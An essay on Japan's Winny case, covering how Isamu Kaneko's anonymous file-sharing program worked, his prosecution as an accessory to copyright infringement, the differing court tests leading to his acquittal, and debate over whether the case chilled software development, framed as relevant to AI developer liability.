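# The Winny case: Isamu Kaneko's prosecution and the liability of AI developers

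## What Winny was and how its author came to be prosecuted

Winny is a Japanese file-sharing program for Windows. Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, wrote it and began giving it away online in May 2002. Two years later, Kyoto police arrested him for helping two users infringe copyright. The lawyer Matsumoto's *ファイル交換ソフトに関する複数関与者の著作権侵害* describes this as the first criminal case in Japan against a developer of file-sharing software. It ended in his acquittal in December 2011. Prosecutors did not accuse Kaneko of sharing files himself, so the courts had to decide how far the author of a general-purpose tool is responsible for what strangers do with it, which is much the same question that developers who publish AI models now face.

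### How the program worked

The best-known earlier file-sharing program was Napster, which the American student Shawn Fanning developed in 1999. Napster's users sent music files straight to each other, but a central server kept the list of who had which file. A central server makes files easy to find, but a court can order it shut down. Record companies and the band Metallica sued, and the service closed in March 2001 (Kamiya, 2015, *Merits and Demerits of Peer-to-Peer (P2P) Technology and File-sharing Software*).

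Winny was a pure peer-to-peer (P2P) program with no central server. Users' computers exchanged data directly, as equals, and passed searches from one to the next. Kaneko based the name on WinMX, a popular program of the time, replacing M and X with the next letters of the alphabet, N and Y.

He kept the protocol closed, so outsiders had to piece it together. Tagami, Hasegawa and Hasegawa, in *Analysis and Application of Passive Peer Influence on Peer-to-Peer Inter-domain Traffic*, describe the transfer of a file roughly like this:

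1. A computer that holds a file sends its neighbours a "key", a small record describing the file and saying where it is.
2. The neighbours pass the key on, about once a second, until it has spread to many computers. Along the way a computer will often replace the holder's details in the key with its own.
3. Someone who wants the file sends a search to neighbouring computers and gets back a matching key.
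4. The searcher's computer asks the holder named in the key for the file. If that computer is only posing as the holder, it fetches the file from the next computer back, stores a copy and passes the file on.

The anonymity came mostly from steps 2 and 4. A user who received a file could see which computer had sent it, but not whether that computer had put the file on the network or was relaying it. Relaying computers also kept copies, so a popular file stayed available after the computer that first shared it went offline. Matsumoto adds that Winny broke each file into fragments and moved these as cache files, which are temporary copies held on users' disks. Winny encrypted the cache files.

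Winny's encryption was weak because every copy of the program contained the decryption key, which anyone with a debugger could extract. Kamiya reports that Kaneko said he had encrypted the traffic mainly to stop people from analysing the program and spreading modified versions that would slow the network down. Kaneko also said users would stay anonymous even if the encryption was broken, because an observer still couldn't tell a user's own uploads from files that had merely passed through the cache. This was only partly right, as someone who could watch enough of the network for long enough could find the first sender.

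Other features made Winny fast and convenient. Users typed in a few words describing their tastes, and the program connected them to people with similar ones, so a file someone wanted was likely to be nearby on the network. They could also leave keywords running, and Winny would download matching files as they appeared. Ban, Ando and Kadobayashi explain in *Monitoring and Analysis of Network Traffic in P2P Environment* that when two computers connected, Winny compared their upload speeds and sent searches mainly towards the faster one. Freenet, an earlier program whose design Winny largely followed, already offered an anonymous network, and Kaneko wanted to find out whether he could combine anonymity with efficiency.

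Those two properties suit anyone who wants to exchange data without being watched. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Decision concerning the case in which the accused was prosecuted for accessoryship* (2011) describes Winny as a way to exchange many kinds of data efficiently while keeping communications secret, with possible uses in various fields. It also calls the program very convenient for infringing copyright, because infringement was hard to detect. Winny had no separate piracy feature that Kaneko could have removed, since the same relays hid people sending private documents and people sending films.

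One part of Winny's design did push ordinary users towards breaking the law. Japanese law at the time allowed people to download copyrighted works for private use, but not to upload them without permission. One of the Supreme Court judges pointed out that a download on Winny led immediately to an upload, since the program offered the new copy to everyone else. Once the network was running, nobody, including Kaneko, could switch it off.

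### Development in public

Kaneko had a doctorate and had worked in industry as a programmer. He announced his project in the download software section of 2channel, a huge message board where anyone could post anonymously. His announcement was post number 47 in its thread, and users began calling him "Mr. 47". He reported his progress in the same thread and worked readers' requests into the program.

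According to the Supreme Court of Japan, Kaneko started work on Winny on 1 April 2002 and released the first trial version on 6 May. He released version 1.00 on 30 December and ended development of the original program with version 1.14 on 5 April 2003. Four days later he began Winny 2, this time aiming to build a large bulletin-board system that would run over a P2P network without a central host. Its first trial version came out on 5 May 2003. Winny 2 still shared files almost exactly as the original had, and the charge against Kaneko concerned two of its versions, both from September 2003.

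Kaneko distributed Winny through a website he ran anonymously. The program was free, and users didn't have to register. The site carried a warning: "Do not exchange illegal files with the use of these software programs." On the 2channel thread, he told testers that distributing other people's works without permission was illegal, and asked them to remember that the trial was meant to test whether Freenet-style P2P could work in practice.

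His private remarks showed more awareness of the potential for abuse. Morita (2010), in *Winny 事件の検討*, summarises Kaneko's emails to his sister, which the trial court took into account. He wrote that software which spreads quickly is mostly software that people can abuse, and that it needs no advertising. He thought that writing such a program was no problem at all, but that an author who openly advertised its potential for abuse would be in trouble. He also wrote that a technology and its uses are separate matters. In the autumn of 2003 he posted an essay on the Winny 2 site arguing that nobody could keep this kind of P2P off the internet, and that the real fault lay in how content sellers collected their money.

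Kamiya argues that Kaneko, as a researcher with a university post, should have developed the program in his laboratory, built in some protection against infringement, and only then released it on a trial basis. Kamiya criticizes him for instead choosing a forum where abuse was very likely and relying on a written notice to prevent it. The Supreme Court viewed the method more favorably, calling free public releases with user feedback a rational way to develop software. I think the two views are compatible, because the court was discussing early release and Kamiya objects largely to the audience.

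### The two users and the charge

The charge against Kaneko rested on crimes committed by two Winny users in September 2003. On 11 and 12 September, one user was connected to the network at home with 25 video games in his upload folder. On 24 and 25 September, another did the same with two films. Kamiya identifies the first as an unemployed 19-year-old from Matsuyama, whose games included *Super Mario Advance*, and the second as a self-employed 41-year-old from Takasaki, who was offering *A Beautiful Mind*. Neither had permission from the copyright holders. Under the Copyright Act, an author's exclusive right to transmit a work to the public includes making it available for transmission, so each man had committed the offence as soon as others could download the files.

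Police got past Winny's anonymity partly through flaws in its newest feature, a built-in forum, according to Anime News Network's *3 Japanese men arrested charged with uploading anime* (2008). Winny 2's structure made it easy to identify the internet address of anyone who opened a discussion thread. The Kyoto police also ran test downloads from both men before making any arrests.

Police arrested the two men on 27 November 2003. China Daily's *Japan police arrest two for file sharing* (2003), an agency report, called it only the second such case in Japan and noted that the entertainment industry had encouraged the crackdown. Courts later sentenced each man to a year in prison, suspended for three years.

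The police also searched Kaneko's home on the day of those arrests, and they came back on 26 December. They took the source code and the laptop on which he developed Winny. Kaneko closed the Winny 2 site, stopped work and signed a pledge not to develop or publish the program again. In an email to the lawyer for the man with the films, he described these steps as voluntary and said he had always planned to stop if the authorities asked.

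The police arrested him anyway, on 10 May 2004 (Matsunawa 2009, *Winny裁判(著作権侵害幇助事件)について*). Under questioning he said that illegal exchange of digital content was unavoidable now that the internet had spread, and that it was wrong to prop up the existing system with police enforcement instead of looking for new ways of doing business. Prosecutors indicted him on 31 May, and he left custody on bail the next day.

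Kaneko was charged as an accessory to the crimes of the two users, who were the principals, meaning the people who committed the crimes themselves. Under Article 62(1) of Japan's Penal Code, an accessory is someone who intentionally makes another person's crime easier. The Supreme Court of Japan requires an act that makes the crime easier, a helper who perceives and accepts that it will, and a crime that the principal actually commits. Prosecutors argued that Kaneko had continued to develop and distribute Winny after magazines and websites had made its illegal use plain. They did not argue that the program itself was illegal. The defence denied the charge entirely and pointed out, among other things, that Kaneko didn't know either man.

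The lack of a server helps explain why Kaneko was prosecuted. Tokyo courts had already held the operator of File Rogue, a Japanese service built like Napster, liable in a civil case, but Winny had no operator. Matsumoto observes that a civil injunction against its developer would have achieved nothing, since he could not control copies he had already released, and that an individual developer would rarely have the money to pay damages. The remaining options were to pursue individual users, whom copyright holders found costly to trace one by one, or to use the criminal law. The Japan Times noted in October 2009 that Fanning had faced a series of civil suits over Napster, while Kaneko faced criminal charges. No copyright holder had complained to Kaneko before the investigation began.

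### Leaks and other harm

Viruses, as well as piracy, gave Winny a bad name. Kamiya writes that they began to spread through files downloaded with it from about March 2004. The best known was Antinny. When a user opened an infected file, the virus searched the computer for particular folders, such as "My Documents", or file types, such as photographs and Word documents, and copied what it found into Winny's upload folder. The owner usually noticed nothing until strangers had the files, and by then other computers on the network held copies that nobody could recall.

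People's emails, chat logs, private photographs and password lists leaked this way, as did companies' business records. Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, repeatedly leaked information, including information about weapons stores. In 2006 it spent ¥4 billion on computers for its personnel and banned private machines from work, but more leaks followed from 2007 onwards. In May 2007 a leak from Tokyo's Metropolitan Police exposed the personal details of some 10,000 people, along with material on gang members, juvenile offenders and reports by victims of sexual assault.

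Internet providers also complained, because file-sharing traffic was crowding their networks. Use of Winny stayed high well after Kaneko's arrest. In *Winny the pooh*, a presentation for the Black Hat security conference, Sugiura (2006) put the number of daily users at 400,000 to 450,000.

The charge concerned only the games and the films, not the leaks. Kamiya suggests that the prosecution may have made the leaks worse, because Kaneko was no longer free to improve Winny when the viruses struck. This is plausible for Antinny, some versions of which leaked files only while Winny was running. It is less plausible for a virus like Yamada Alternative, which turned the infected computer into a web server and published its contents without using Winny. A repaired version of Winny would also have protected only the people who installed it.

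Hearings opened at the Kyoto District Court in September 2004, and the case then went through three courts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2006 | The Kyoto District Court convicts Kaneko and fines him ¥1.5 million. Prosecutors had asked for a year in prison. Both sides appeal. |
| 8 October 2009 | The Osaka High Court overturns the conviction and acquits him. Prosecutors appeal. |
| 19 December 2011 | The Supreme Court dismisses the prosecutors' appeal by four votes to one, and the acquittal becomes final. |
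| 6 July 2013 | Kaneko dies of a heart attack, aged 42. |

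## When the courts thought a software author becomes an accessory

Read literally, the definition of an accessory in Japanese law covers a good deal of ordinary trade. Toyoda (2012), in *幇助犯における「線引き」の問題について*, uses the standard example of a hardware shop assistant who sells a screwdriver knowing that the customer plans a burglary. The customer then uses it to break into a house. The assistant knowingly helped the burglar, but did so through an ordinary sale.

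Criminal lawyers call this a neutral act, meaning an everyday or lawful act that someone else may use for a crime, and they have never agreed on when to punish it. *再論 Winny事件* (Itayama, 2026), a student article from Kyushu University, reviews the main theories, many of them German. Günther Jakobs, who came up with the screwdriver example in 1977, asked whether the sale would still make sense without the burglary. Selling an ordinary screwdriver would, because the shop makes its profit anyway, but selling one specially suited to break-ins would not. Claus Roxin cared more about what the seller knew. A seller who is certain of the burglary is liable, while one who only suspects it is entitled to trust people not to commit crimes, unless, for example, the customer has just come from a street fight and asks for a hammer. In Japan, Shimada asked whether the shop next door would have innocently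 sold the same screwdriver. Toyoda asked whether the seller had tailored the help to the crime, for instance by cutting a special key that a burglar ordered.

Winny fits none of these well, because Kaneko, unlike an ironmonger, never met the people he supplied. Kamei (2014), in *Winny 事件最高裁決定と「中立的行為」論*, looked at the earlier Japanese cases. In 1932 a court convicted a poultry dealer who had knowingly sold gamecocks to people running a cockfighting den. In 1990 another convicted the printers of a booklet advertising prostitutes. Those suppliers had dealt with particular customers. The closest parallel is the Wizard, a cover that hid number plates from speed cameras. An Osaka court convicted its seller in 2000, but he sold it mainly by mail order to customers he could identify. None of the courts relied on a theory of neutral acts. Kamei thinks Winny was difficult mainly because Kaneko released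 it to an unspecified public, and less because it was neutral.

### Kyoto: use, awareness and attitude

The defence told the Kyoto District Court that an accessory must help a particular person. It also argued that the Copyright Act lists the tools whose supply is a crime, such as programs for defeating copy protection, so supplying any other tool is not a crime. The court rejected both arguments. It found that Winny had given the two users the means to infringe and that its anonymity had made the crime psychologically easier.

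The court accepted that the technology was neutral in value and that it would be wrong to treat everyone who supplies such technology as a criminal. In its judgment of 13 December 2006, it held that whether supplying the technology is lawful depends on how people actually use it, what the supplier knows about that use, and the supplier's attitude when supplying it. All three counted against Kaneko. Much of what people exchanged on file-sharing networks was copyrighted, and Winny had a reputation as a safe way to infringe. Kaneko knew this, accepted it, hoped that new business models would come out of it, and kept releasing new versions. The court fined him ¥1.5 million, though it did not find that he had wanted infringement to spread.

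Kojima (2008), in *ファイル交換ソフト Winny の開発・提供を行った者が著作権法違反幇助罪に問われた事例*, makes the best case for the conviction. Kaneko kept improving and releasing the program after he learned what people did with it. Unlike a shopkeeper with a vague suspicion, he could be sure that some users would infringe, even if he couldn't name them. A 1935 judgment had already held that a helper need not know who will commit the crime. Kojima also thought the Kyoto test allowed courts to acquit the author of a program that people used almost entirely lawfully.

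Kojima reports that Toyoda objected to the structure of the test. Toyoda argued that what a person knows is a matter of intent, and that a court should first decide whether the act was unlawful without considering the person's state of mind. But Toyoda would also have convicted Kaneko, reasoning that offering anonymity to file-sharers when so many of them were infringing was help tailored to the crime.

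### Osaka: recommending the crime

The Osaka High Court (2009) had more practical objections to the Kyoto court's test. Kaneko had released one version after another for about 16 months before the two versions named in the charges. If the early releases were lawful, the test gave no way to determine at which version he became a criminal. It also gave developers no way to find out what users were doing, or what proportion of infringement was too much. The Kyoto court had drawn on Kaneko's private emails to his sister and on remarks he published after the releases. The appeal judges could not tell whether an author's attitude had to be visible on the internet to count, or by when.

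The courts treated publishing neutral software that others misuse as a new type of accessoryship, which called for caution under the principle that criminal law must define crimes in advance. A developer who publishes software cannot know who downloads it or what they intend. The limitation period for an accessory starts only when the principal's crime ends, so the author of a neutral program could face prosecution for as long as anyone went on misusing it.

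The court held on 8 October 2009 that a software author becomes an accessory only if he knows and accepts that some users will probably break the law and also recommends the software, on the internet, for solely or mainly unlawful use. The judges found that Kaneko did know and accept this, but that he had never recommended Winny for such use. He had announced the project after the arrest of some WinMX users, which had struck him as wrong, and had promised 2channel's readers something more anonymous. But he had also repeated his website's warning in the file that came with the program, and in October 2002 he had posted an idea for a system that would reliably charge everyone who downloaded a file.

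The U.S. Supreme Court had adopted a similar rule for civil cases in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). Under that rule, someone who distributes a device with the aim of promoting infringement, shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the resulting infringement. Vogele's *Grokster, Japan Style* compares *Grokster* to the Kyoto conviction, but the Osaka High Court's rule is much closer to *Grokster*.

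Osaka's rule is attractive because it depends on something authors control. They can check what they have said about a program before they release it, and they will not become criminals because strangers later change how they use it. But an author could knowingly release a program that nearly everyone uses for crime and avoid liability by saying nothing. Itayama quotes Shimada's objection that a special requirement for software on the internet makes no sense within the general law of accessories, and adds that Toyoda criticised the judgment on similar grounds. Kamei points out that the limitation problem also arises outside software. Someone who gives a crowbar to a known burglar faces it if the burglar waits ten years to use it.

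### The Supreme Court's two routes to guilt

The Supreme Court agreed with the critics of the Osaka High Court's rule. It found no good reason to require a recommendation in every case, regardless of the software's nature and how people used it, and held that the High Court had misread Article 62 of the Penal Code. Four of the five judges nonetheless upheld the acquittal on 19 December 2011.

They thought the ordinary definition of an accessory was too broad for a case like this one. Each user decides whether to infringe with a program like Winny. Opinions of new software can vary widely, and developers have to work fast. To avoid an "excessive chilling effect" on development, by which they meant discouraging lawful and useful work through fear of punishment, the judges held that a general possibility of misuse is not enough, even if the author knows of it and someone does infringe. There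 has to be a concrete state of infringing use, which the author perceives and accepts. This can happen in either of two ways:

1. **A specific infringement.** The author perceives and accepts that someone is about to commit a particular infringement with the software, releases it anyway, and that infringement takes place.
2. **Widespread infringement.** Given the nature of the software, the way people actually use it and the way the author supplies it, it is highly probable that a non-exceptional range of the people who obtain it will use it to infringe. The author perceives and accepts this high probability, releases the software anyway, and someone does infringe with it.

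The Supreme Court of Japan's provisional English translation joins these conditions with "and", which would make a conviction almost impossible. In the original Japanese, they are alternatives. The translation also refers to "a wide range of persons", while the Japanese refers only to a range of people that cannot be called exceptional.

Kaneko clearly had no particular infringement in mind, so his liability depended on the test for widespread infringement. The majority first considered the facts apart from what he knew. Winny was well suited to infringement, and about 40% of the files on the network appeared to be copyrighted works shared without permission. Kaneko had offered the program free, continuously and to anyone. The majority said it could not deny that a non-exceptional range of users was highly likely to infringe, which met the objective half of the test.

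### What the surveys measured

The Osaka High Court's judgment details the three surveys the courts had. None of them dates from September 2003, when Kaneko released the two versions of Winny named in the charge.

| Survey | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2004, Association of Copyright for Computer Software | Files by type | Unauthorised: 92% of music, 94% of video, 87% of software |
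| 2005, Tatsuo Tanaka, economist at Keio University | 1.2 million files on Winny | About 40% were straight copies of commercial works |
| September 2007, Association of Copyright for Computer Software | About 20,000 files on Winny | 51.41% were copyrighted works, of which 92.5% were unauthorised |

The Kyoto court relied on the 2004 figures, which show far more infringement than the others. Part of the gap is probably due to different denominators. The 2004 percentages are shares of music, of video and of software, while the later ones are shares of everything on the network. In the 2007 survey too, more than nine in ten copyrighted works were unauthorised, but copyrighted works made up only half the files, so about 47% of all files were unauthorised.

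Justice Takehiko Otani, the only dissenter, used the two later surveys to argue that infringement on Winny was far from exceptional. Tanaka's sample consisted of 1.2 million file keys, and 40% of that is 480,000, so the sample alone pointed to more than 400,000 copies of commercial works. Otani rounded the 2007 results to about 50% and about 90%, which multiply to 45%.

He also roughly estimated how many people were infringing. Japan had slightly more than 30 million internet users at the time. One survey suggested that about 3% of them, or some 900,000 people, shared files, and that about a third of these, some 300,000, used Winny more than any other program. If the share of users who infringed was the same as the share of files that infringed, about 120,000 people were infringing.

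That last step is weak, because a few people with huge collections can account for a large share of the files. The error could also be in the other direction, since Winny turned people who had only meant to download into uploaders. Otani accepted that the surveys had flaws and that the figures had to be somewhat lower for 2003, when fewer people shared files. His conclusion holds even after a large correction, since a quarter of his estimate would still be 30,000 people.

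The decision does not make 40% a legal threshold. The majority said there was no accurate evidence of how people used Winny in 2003, and took 40% as a figure that even the evidence cited by the High Court supported. It weighed that figure together with Winny's design and its unrestricted release. About 40% was enough for a program with that design and that kind of release, but the decision leaves open whether 10% would be enough, or whether 40% would be enough for a program that the author gave only to selected users. The 40% is also a share of files, while the test concerns people. A percentage can help show whether infringing use is "not exceptional", but can't settle it. Kamei cites Shimada's reading of the phrase as partly a value judgment about when one can no longer say that the blame lies solely with the users who break the law.

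### What Kaneko knew

The acquittal rested entirely on Kaneko's state of mind. According to Shimada (2012), in *Supreme Court Decision on the 'Winny' Case*, the court found it proved that more than an exceptional few users were infringing, but not that Kaneko knew this. The majority accepted that he knew some users would infringe and that their number was growing.

Three facts suggested that Kaneko did know, but none persuaded the majority. He had discussed Winny in an online thread where many likely infringers were posting, but others in the thread had objected to illegal use. He read magazines that described Winny as safe from arrest, but their picture of it was inaccurate. He had also downloaded large numbers of probably copyrighted files from the network, but he could learn little about the network as a whole from his own downloads. The majority believed that he was mainly interested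 in whether the technology worked. It noted that the business model he hoped for assumed proper protection for authors, and that Winny 2 made the people who opened forum threads easy to identify, which would be odd if he cared only about anonymity. The majority did not mention the emails to his sister, which had counted against him in Kyoto.

Otani agreed with the majority's test and looked at the same three facts, but drew the opposite conclusion. Kaneko could not have known the figure of 40%, because nobody had measured it. But he had built the program, so he knew how well it suited infringers, and he knew that anyone could download it. He must have learned from the thread, the magazines and his own downloads that infringement was spreading well beyond a few exceptional users. Otani accepted that Kaneko was a researcher absorbed in his work who paid little attention to its side effects,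 but did not think this showed he was unaware of them.

Otani seems to have the better argument on this point. The majority faulted the magazines for inaccuracy, but a reader can still learn from inaccurate reports that a practice is common. If an author needs something close to a reliable estimate, almost no developer could have had the required knowledge in 2003. Itayama observes that the case looked like ordinary general intent, where the helper knows that crimes will follow but not who will commit them, and that one can read the majority as demanding more. The majority's best reply is that, because this was a criminal trial, the prosecution had to prove Kaneko knew that infringers had become a non-exceptional range of users, and not just that their number was growing.

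The judges also disagreed about Kaneko's warnings. The majority treated his constant warnings not to infringe as evidence that he lacked the intent of an accessory. Otani thought Kaneko had given them because he saw the risk. In Otani's view, the warnings showed that infringement wasn't Kaneko's aim, but an accessory doesn't need that aim, and Kaneko had kept supplying the program without doing anything to restrain misuse.

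The warnings don't prove much either way. Everyone agreed that Kaneko knew some people would infringe, and the open question was whether he knew how many. He posted his message to testers in October 2002, eleven months before the releases in the charge, so it can hardly show what he knew about the scale of infringement in September 2003. It is better evidence of whether he accepted infringement, but Otani has a point here, since people can disapprove of a result and still go ahead knowing it will follow. Either view would also have awkward effects as a general rule, because developers could protect themselves with a line of boilerplate under the majority's view and would have a reason not to warn anyone under Otani's.

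Kamei broadly supports the majority's framework and defends it against a critic who thought Winny's usefulness should have ruled out aiding altogether. Kamei replies that kitchen knives are useful too, and that by this argument nobody could ever be an accessory by supplying one, whoever the buyer was. Itayama also prefers the Supreme Court's test to the two before it but still finds it vague, because it is hard to judge whether a developer knew that a non-exceptional range of users was breaking the law. The Osaka High Court had made much the same complaint about the Kyoto District Court's test. The Supreme Court was more specific about what has to be widespread, but a developer who sees misuse growing still can't tell when to stop providing the software.

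Otani decided that Winny's usefulness did not excuse Kaneko if he met the definition of an accessory, because the requirement of a high probability of infringement already made allowance for usefulness. But he agreed that quick resort to criminal penalties could hold back technology, and said that the authorities had acted too hastily. They had begun investigating before any rights holder had complained to Kaneko and before any public warning to the providers of such software. They had then prosecuted him on the premise that he meant to spread infringement, which Otani, like the majority, did not believe. Otani would have taken this into account in the sentence, along with Kaneko's not having sought profit and his prompt closure of his website when the police approached him.

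## Whether the prosecution discouraged software development in Japan

Kaneko raised the concern about a chilling effect before the Supreme Court did in 2011. In a statement on 13 December 2006, the day he was convicted, he said his biggest worry was that many developers would "shy away from developing useful technologies" because they might become accessories in some vague way. The quotation comes from the English version published by the internet entrepreneur Joi Ito.

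Shinji Yamane, who headed the Japanese chapter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, noted that the Kyoto court had convicted Kaneko without finding him malicious, and thought this left the line between guilty and innocent developers unclear. A commentator at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (2006) shared Kaneko's concern. The Japan Times described the verdict in an editorial as a warning to people who encourage illegal copying, but thought it could also discourage engineers and researchers. The paper welcomed the Osaka acquittal in *Winny creator rightly acquitted* (2009) and called the arrest absurd in the headline of a 2011 editorial.

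Network engineers in the WIDE Project, a Japanese internet research consortium, formed a group in March 2007 after a talk by Toshimitsu Dan, the lawyer who ran Kaneko's defence team. In a draft manifesto in the WIDE Project's 2007 annual report, they argued that nobody can foresee every misuse of a new technology, so developers have to release early versions and fix problems as they appear. If police can arrest developers at that stage without first asking them to fix the problem, the engineers argued, the safe course is to release nothing. They accepted some duties in return, such as peer review and trials in fairly closed groups.

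Iwao Kidokoro of the International University of Japan makes the largest claim, arguing in *日本のイノベーションを阻んだ時代遅れの著作権法解釈* (2023) that an outdated reading of copyright law held back innovation in Japan, with Winny as the leading example. In his account, developers stopped working on anything in copyright's grey areas, some supervisors told researchers to publish abroad, and P2P research reportedly lost its funding. Meanwhile, Skype, iTunes and YouTube took the world market. He quotes Hiroyuki Nishimura, a founder of 2channel, who thought Japanese technology might have earned money all over the world if Kaneko had been able to keep working. If Nishimura is right, Kidokoro writes, Japan can never make up for the seven and a half years between Kaneko's arrest and acquittal.

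Kidokoro also quotes the Supreme Court as rebuking the authorities for their haste. The passage actually comes from Otani's dissent.

### Later prosecutions of programmers

Dan sees the Winny case as the start of a pattern of prosecutions over software. In a 2019 lecture to engineers, he discussed a series of them, including the Coinhive and alert-loop cases, and advised anyone under investigation to say nothing and call a lawyer.

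The Coinhive case concerned a website for sharing information about songs made with Vocaloid, a singing-voice synthesiser. According to SOFTIC, Japan's Software Information Center, the site had about 30,000 page views a month in 2017, and advertising paid its costs. The operator wanted another source of income, so they added Coinhive, a script that made visitors' computers mine cryptocurrency while the page was open. The site didn't ask visitors' permission. Prosecutors charged the operator with storing a program that gives computers improper commands, an offence aimed at malware.

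The office of the politician Taro Yamada (2022) compares the three judgments. The Yokohama District Court acquitted the operator in March 2019, the Tokyo High Court imposed a fine of ¥100,000 in February 2020, and the Supreme Court acquitted the operator on 20 January 2022. All three courts found that the script acted against visitors' intentions, but they disagreed over whether it was improper. The Supreme Court decided it wasn't, because the script used only part of the processor's capacity, visitors would not notice the slowdown, and it differed little from scripts that display advertisements.

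The alert-loop case was about JavaScript that kept reopening a pop-up message. Police treated it as an attempt to run malware on other people's computers, but prosecutors decided in May 2019 not to indict.

Yamada's office groups both cases with Winny as investigations that held back innovation. The legal connection is loose, because Japan added the malware offences to its Penal Code only in 2011, and prosecutors charged the Coinhive operator as a principal, not as an accessory to someone else's crime. Dan's list also includes a man convicted under trademark law for selling modified iPhones, a case that has little to do with whether programmers dare to publish new work.

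The comparison is more convincing as a description of the burden an investigation places on suspects, even those who go free. Dan told the engineers that police take a suspect's computer in the first search, then take its replacement when they make the arrest. Both are out of date by the time police return them. The Coinhive operator waited almost three years between the first acquittal and the final one. A developer deciding whether to publish something may care more about these burdens than about the eventual verdict.

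### The film

Yusaku Matsumoto's film *Winny* opened in Japan on 10 March 2023. It follows Kaneko, played by Masahiro Higashide, from the program's release to his arrest and his trial in Kyoto, with Dan as the other main character. A second storyline follows Toshiro Senba, an officer who exposed slush funds in the Ehime police. Matsumoto told M&A Online that he added Senba to give a wider view of the period. Senba's story also gives viewers a reason to distrust the police that is unrelated to the charge against Kaneko.

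Matsumoto said he wanted to restore Kaneko's honour, and thought that Kaneko's decision to fight on held a message for future engineers. He also wanted a neutral film, because Winny was excellent technology but had also caused problems. He and his co-writer read seven years of court records. He and Higashide describe the rest of the preparation in CINEMORE's *"Winny" Director Yusaku Matsumoto x Masahiro Higashide*. Lawyers re-enacted the trial for the actors, and the film-makers invented the scenes in which Kaneko is alone. Dan was always on set, and rented a cooler for it at his own expense. Although Matsumoto wanted to be neutral, so much help from the defence made the film likely to present the case largely as the defence did.

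The distributor's representative told CINEMORE that the company first planned to show the film *Winny* only in small arthouse cinemas, then expanded the release to multiplexes across the country. The film also played at the Japan Cuts festival, according to Asian Movie Pulse.

Matsumoto chose not to dramatise the appeals because seven years would not fit into a two-hour film and he didn't want audiences to leave satisfied by a courtroom victory. People he interviewed had told him that the case had no winners. His choice suits a film about what Kaneko lost, but it leaves out most of the law. The film covers the conviction under the Kyoto test, but not the Supreme Court's rule or that court's view of how widespread misuse was.

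A chilling effect depends on what developers believe the law to be. Matsumoto pointed out that the press covered Kaneko's conviction much more heavily than his acquittal, and that some people may still think he was guilty. The conviction could therefore have continued to discourage developers after it was overturned.

### The years Kaneko lost

Kaneko's own loss is the best documented. He stopped developing Winny 2 at the end of 2003, before finishing its serverless bulletin board. His acquittal became final eight years later, and he died a year and a half after that. Kidokoro counts only six months of that time as a return to research.

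Kaneko went on working in P2P technology during the trial, so Kidokoro goes too far in writing that he could develop nothing new in the field. According to minutes in the WIDE Project's 2007 report, Dan told engineers that Internet Initiative Japan, a large internet provider, had formally adopted SkeedCast, a commercial system for distributing files. The following month, Kaneko sat on a panel as a representative of Dreamboat, the company behind SkeedCast. He did, however, lose his own project and a great deal of time.

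Matsumoto suggests that Kaneko could have paid the ¥1.5 million fine in 2006 and gone back to programming. This probably overstates his freedom to choose. The prosecutors also appealed (The Japan Times, *File share developer appeals penalty*, 2009), so paying would not necessarily have ended the case.

It is much harder to know what else Kaneko would have made. Jun Murai, whom many call the father of the Japanese internet, described Winny as the kind of masterpiece that appears once in ten years, but that is weak evidence about what Kaneko would have written next. A better estimate would start from his notes and code, and compare his work before the arrest with his work at Dreamboat.

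### Whether the case stopped him from repairing Winny

Winny's users would have borne part of this loss. In a common version of the story, Kaneko could have protected them from the leak viruses, but the charge prevented him from releasing a fix. Kamiya suggests something like this, and Kidokoro writes more generally that Kaneko could not improve the program.

The nearest thing to a documentary source is a remark from Kaneko's lawyer, reported in two warnings about Winny that Japan Vulnerability Notes (JVN), the official database of software flaws, published in August 2010. JVN's *Winny BBS information processing vulnerability* (2010) describes a flaw that let attackers use people's computers to flood other machines with traffic. JVN's *Winny vulnerable to buffer overflow* (2010) describes another that could let an attacker run code on a user's computer. Both notices report the lawyer as saying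 that there was no timetable for an update because of the litigation, and both advise people to stop using Winny.

The lawyer was speaking for one side, but the explanation is believable because the charge was about releasing new versions, so another release during the trial would have been a serious risk. The database also supports the claim that no repair came out. Kaneko confirmed an earlier flaw in April 2006, in JVN's *Information from Isamu Kaneko* (2006), and the newest version affected then was still the newest one affected in 2010.

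But the leaks came from Antinny, which relied on people opening infected files rather than on these flaws. Kaneko might have made that harder, perhaps with a warning or a check on what entered the upload folder, but the lawyer's remark isn't about that kind of repair. No repair could have recalled files that had already leaked.

Kaneko had already pledged to stop developing Winny by the time the viruses began to spread. He called the pledge voluntary, but Dan says that police gave him a text and told him to copy it out. If Dan is right, the police were already keeping Kaneko from repairing Winny before he was charged.

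### Projects that other developers gave up

The 2006 warning was mainly about other people's work, where the evidence is much weaker and consists mostly of testimony from people who were campaigning for Kaneko.

In April 2007, 39 people attended a meeting that the WIDE engineers helped to organise. Okuno, one of Kaneko's lawyers, said the defence had to prove, not just assert, that the verdict would harm developers. He asked the engineers for signed statements, especially examples of technology they had given up developing. This was the right thing to ask, but the answers would not be a fair sample, because defence lawyers were collecting them and had offered to polish them. A participant named Iwamoto said at the meeting that 100 or 500 pieces of work had been shelved and could not be released. The minutes don't record why, and developers abandon projects for many reasons other than fear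 of prosecution.

Kidokoro reports that P2P research lost its funding but gives no names or figures, and the claim can't be true of all such research. Kawashima, Ohzahata and Nakao's *Studies on Measurement and Control for P2P File Sharing Networks* describes a project that ran on a government grant of ¥19.24 million from 2008 to 2010, while Kaneko's case was still in the courts. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications backed a larger effort to analyse eight file-sharing programs, control their traffic, and detect and delete leaked files. All of this money went into measuring or restraining P2P networks. Researchers who wanted to build better ones may well have found it harder to get support.

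The prosecution also didn't stop new file-sharing programs from appearing. According to *Winny File Sharing Developer Isamu Kaneko Passes Away at 42* (Loo, 2013), another anonymous developer released a successor called Share during Kaneko's arrest and trial. The prosecution may have mainly deterred developers with an employer and a reputation, since they had more to lose than someone nobody could identify.

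A sound test would compare the number of P2P programs that Japanese developers released each year with the numbers for similar programs abroad and for Japanese software that carried no copyright risk. If the prosecution discouraged development, P2P releases in Japan should have fallen after the arrest in 2004 or the conviction in 2006, and perhaps recovered after the acquittals. Researchers would also need to ask developers who had taken no part in the campaign which projects they dropped, when and why. Neither Kidokoro nor Dan offers such evidence. Its absence does not show that the prosecution had no effect, because unpublished work leaves few traces.

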